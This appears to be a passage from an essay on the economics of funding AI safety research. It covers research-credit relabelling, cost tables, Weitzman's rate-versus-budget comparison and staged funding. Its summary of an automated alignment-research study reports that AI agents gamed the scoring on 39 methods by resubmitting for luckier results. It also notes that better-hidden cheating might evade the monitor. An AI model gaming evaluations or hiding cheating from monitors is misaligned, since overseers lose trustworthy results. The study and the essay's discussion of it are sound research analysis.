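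In the Chinese study's simulations, an ordinary credit cost much less per unit of research than the threshold scheme if firms didn't relabel. The two cost the same when about 14 percent of reported research was relabelled, and the credit cost more at 24 percent. Auditors can concentrate on fewer firms under the threshold scheme, because the credit is open to every firm.

The 24.2 percent figure may not carry over to AI companies. There are few leading developers, so officials could audit every large claim. But safety and capability research can use the same staff and chips, which makes relabelling harder to detect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have a harder time telling which kind of research the computing is for. Auditors could use the Chinese test to check whether a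 company's reported capability spending falls just as its safety spending rises.

Britain's experience with research tax relief suggests that audits help, and that estimates made without random checks can be far too low. ICAEW, an accountancy body, reports that random checks raised the tax authority's estimate of error and fraud in the relief for 2020–21 from 3.6 percent to 16.7 percent. These figures include honest mistakes and other false claims as well as relabelling. After tighter checks, the rate fell from 17.6 percent in 2021–22 to 9.9 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The accountancy firm Azets gives 6.4 percent for 2023–24 and an official estimate of about 5.3 percent since then. That was still high enough for the state auditor, the NAO, to qualify its opinion on the tax authority's accounts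 for 2025–26.

### What a dollar achieves

Even if every dollar goes to real safety research, a funder needs to know what the research achieves. Expert judgement gives only part of the answer. In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers estimated how large the risk is, but their answers don't show how far safety research would reduce it. Coefficient Giving's estimates of relative cost-effectiveness help a donor choose between projects, but they don't show how much any project lowers the risk. Forecasts of whether a project will meet its own goals don't show this either.

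Tests of particular methods provide firmer evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and revealing private information.

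For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw how it scored on three to five safety benchmarks. They could see each other's results. The system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs aimed at stopping models from giving in to users' beliefs, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

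Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents had an advantage, because they could test and improve about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise theirs. The agents' best score is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of about 150 somewhat noisy scores.

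An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. One human idea could cost up to $1,200.

The approach works only when researchers can already measure the failure, so it can't yet replace work on problems where people struggle to judge the answer, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Training against a single benchmark also didn't improve results on other tests, so a funder that pays for progress on one score may get little else. Agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitoring system caught these cases, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might escape it.

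### Cheaper research and the right budget

Cheaper research can raise the right budget, because each dollar achieves more, or lower it, because the same reduction in risk takes fewer dollars. The table applies both effects to Jones's baseline:

| Effectiveness of a dollar, compared with Jones's baseline | Best share of GDP, as Jones calculates it | Best share, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
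| One fifth | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 13% | 0 |
| Same | 15.8% | 0 |
| Twice | 13% | 0 |
| Five times | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Ten times | 5.2% | 2.0% |

In Jones's calculation, the best budget falls from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero if spending is five times less effective. Nobody knows the effect of safety spending to within a factor of five, so the model can't be used to rule out either budget. When all ten years of cost are counted, making spending five times more effective raises the best budget instead of lowering it.

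At $4 an hour instead of $150, the safety research work that agents can take over becomes almost 40 times cheaper, but the rest does not. If that work makes up 30 percent of a project's cost, the whole project becomes only 29 percent cheaper, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much research. The remaining cost pays people to choose the problems, build good tests and check the results, and funders may need to move money towards that work.

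The same kind of agents can also speed up capability research, which could raise the risk and the need for safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because the harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, which would make each test take much longer.

### Why nobody can count avoided catastrophes

A road-safety agency can compare deaths before and after installing a barrier, or on roads with and without one. Researchers can't measure how safety research affects the risk of human extinction from AI in this way, because extinction could happen only once and there is no second world to compare with ours.

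Suppose a research programme lowers the risk of catastrophe over a decade from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, the reduction that a full year's GDP buys in Jones's baseline. To detect this reliably, a researcher would need to observe about 22,000 worlds with the programme and 22,000 without it. In our single world, a decade without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely either way. After such a decade, a funder who was 50 percent confident at the start that the programme worked should be about 50.06 percent confident.

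Because catastrophes are rare, funders have to judge safety research by more frequent events, such as failed tests, smaller accidents and attempts to misuse models. These events are useful measures if the weaknesses behind them would also cause a catastrophe. But a fall in minor accidents could also mean that models have become more competent, or that companies report fewer problems.

### A fixed rate or a fixed budget?

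A government that doesn't know the right amount of research can fix the match rate and let the amount vary, or fix the budget, which roughly fixes the amount. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two kinds of policy in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). Which works better depends on how quickly the cost and the benefit of another unit of research change as the amount grows.

Suppose a government expects 100 safety projects to be the right number, with the 100th costing $1 million and bringing $1 million of benefit. Each further project costs $10,000 more than the one before, because good researchers become harder to find. After the government sets its policy, every project turns out to cost either $200,000 more or $200,000 less than expected, and researchers know which but the government doesn't.

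If the government pays a fixed $1 million per project, researchers do 80 projects when costs are high and 120 when they are low. If it fixes the number, they do 100 either way. The loss is how much worse off society is than with the best number of projects:

| Fall in benefit with each further project | Best number (high or low cost) | Loss with a fixed rate | Loss with a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
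| $2,000 | 83 or 117 | $0.07 million | $1.67 million |
| $40,000 | 96 or 104 | $6.4 million | $0.4 million |

In general, the advantage of the fixed rate is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

Each project raises the cost of the next by c and lowers its benefit by b, and σ² is the variance of the unexpected change in cost. The fixed rate is better when c is larger than b.

A fixed rate suits AI safety research better than a fixed budget if Jones's risk formula is roughly right. Under that formula, the benefit of another dollar barely falls at today's scale. Costs probably rise quickly because skilled people are scarce. A fixed budget would be better if the main aim were to complete a particular set of protections and going further would add little benefit.

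Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula. If costs and benefits vary independently, a mistake about how much research lowers the risk does the same damage under either policy. That uncertainty is the biggest in AI safety, and it affects how generous a policy should be, but it gives no reason to prefer a rate to a budget.

Weitzman's comparison also assumes that the government can tell what it is paying for. Under a fixed match rate, other spending relabelled as safety research raises the government's bill without limit, while a fixed budget caps the loss. A match with a maximum total payment is a reasonable compromise. A fixed budget doesn't fix the quantity of research, though, because if costs rise by 20 percent, the same money buys about a sixth less.

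### Raising support in stages

Governments and foundations could start with a moderate sum, measure the results and give more if the research seems to work. This limits waste if it doesn't, and gives the field time to train people. But if dangerous systems arrive soon, the extra money may come too late.

Suppose a full programme costs $1 billion a year. There is a 50 percent chance that it brings benefits worth $3 billion a year, and otherwise it brings none. After two years, the funder learns which is true. A pilot costs a tenth as much, brings a tenth of the benefit and gives the same information. The table shows the average net gain if benefits stop when dangerous systems arrive:

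| Time until dangerous systems arrive | Full programme, no review | Two-year pilot, then decide | Full programme, review after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $5.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 3 years | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |

The pilot does much better than a full programme that never changes if ten years are available, but worse if only three are, because the funder spends most of those three years learning. The two do equally well at a little under four years. Starting at full scale and reviewing after two years does best in both cases, but only if the field has enough people to use the money well from the start.

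The gain from a review also depends on how much the funder learns from it. If the funder learns nothing from the review and in effect stops at random half the time, the ten-year programme's average gain falls from $5 billion without a review to $3 billion with one. Two years is probably long enough to see whether methods work on unfamiliar tests and larger models and whether developers adopt them, but it is too short to show whether they prevent catastrophes. Poor early results should therefore count for less against basic research than against a method that was supposed to work immediately.
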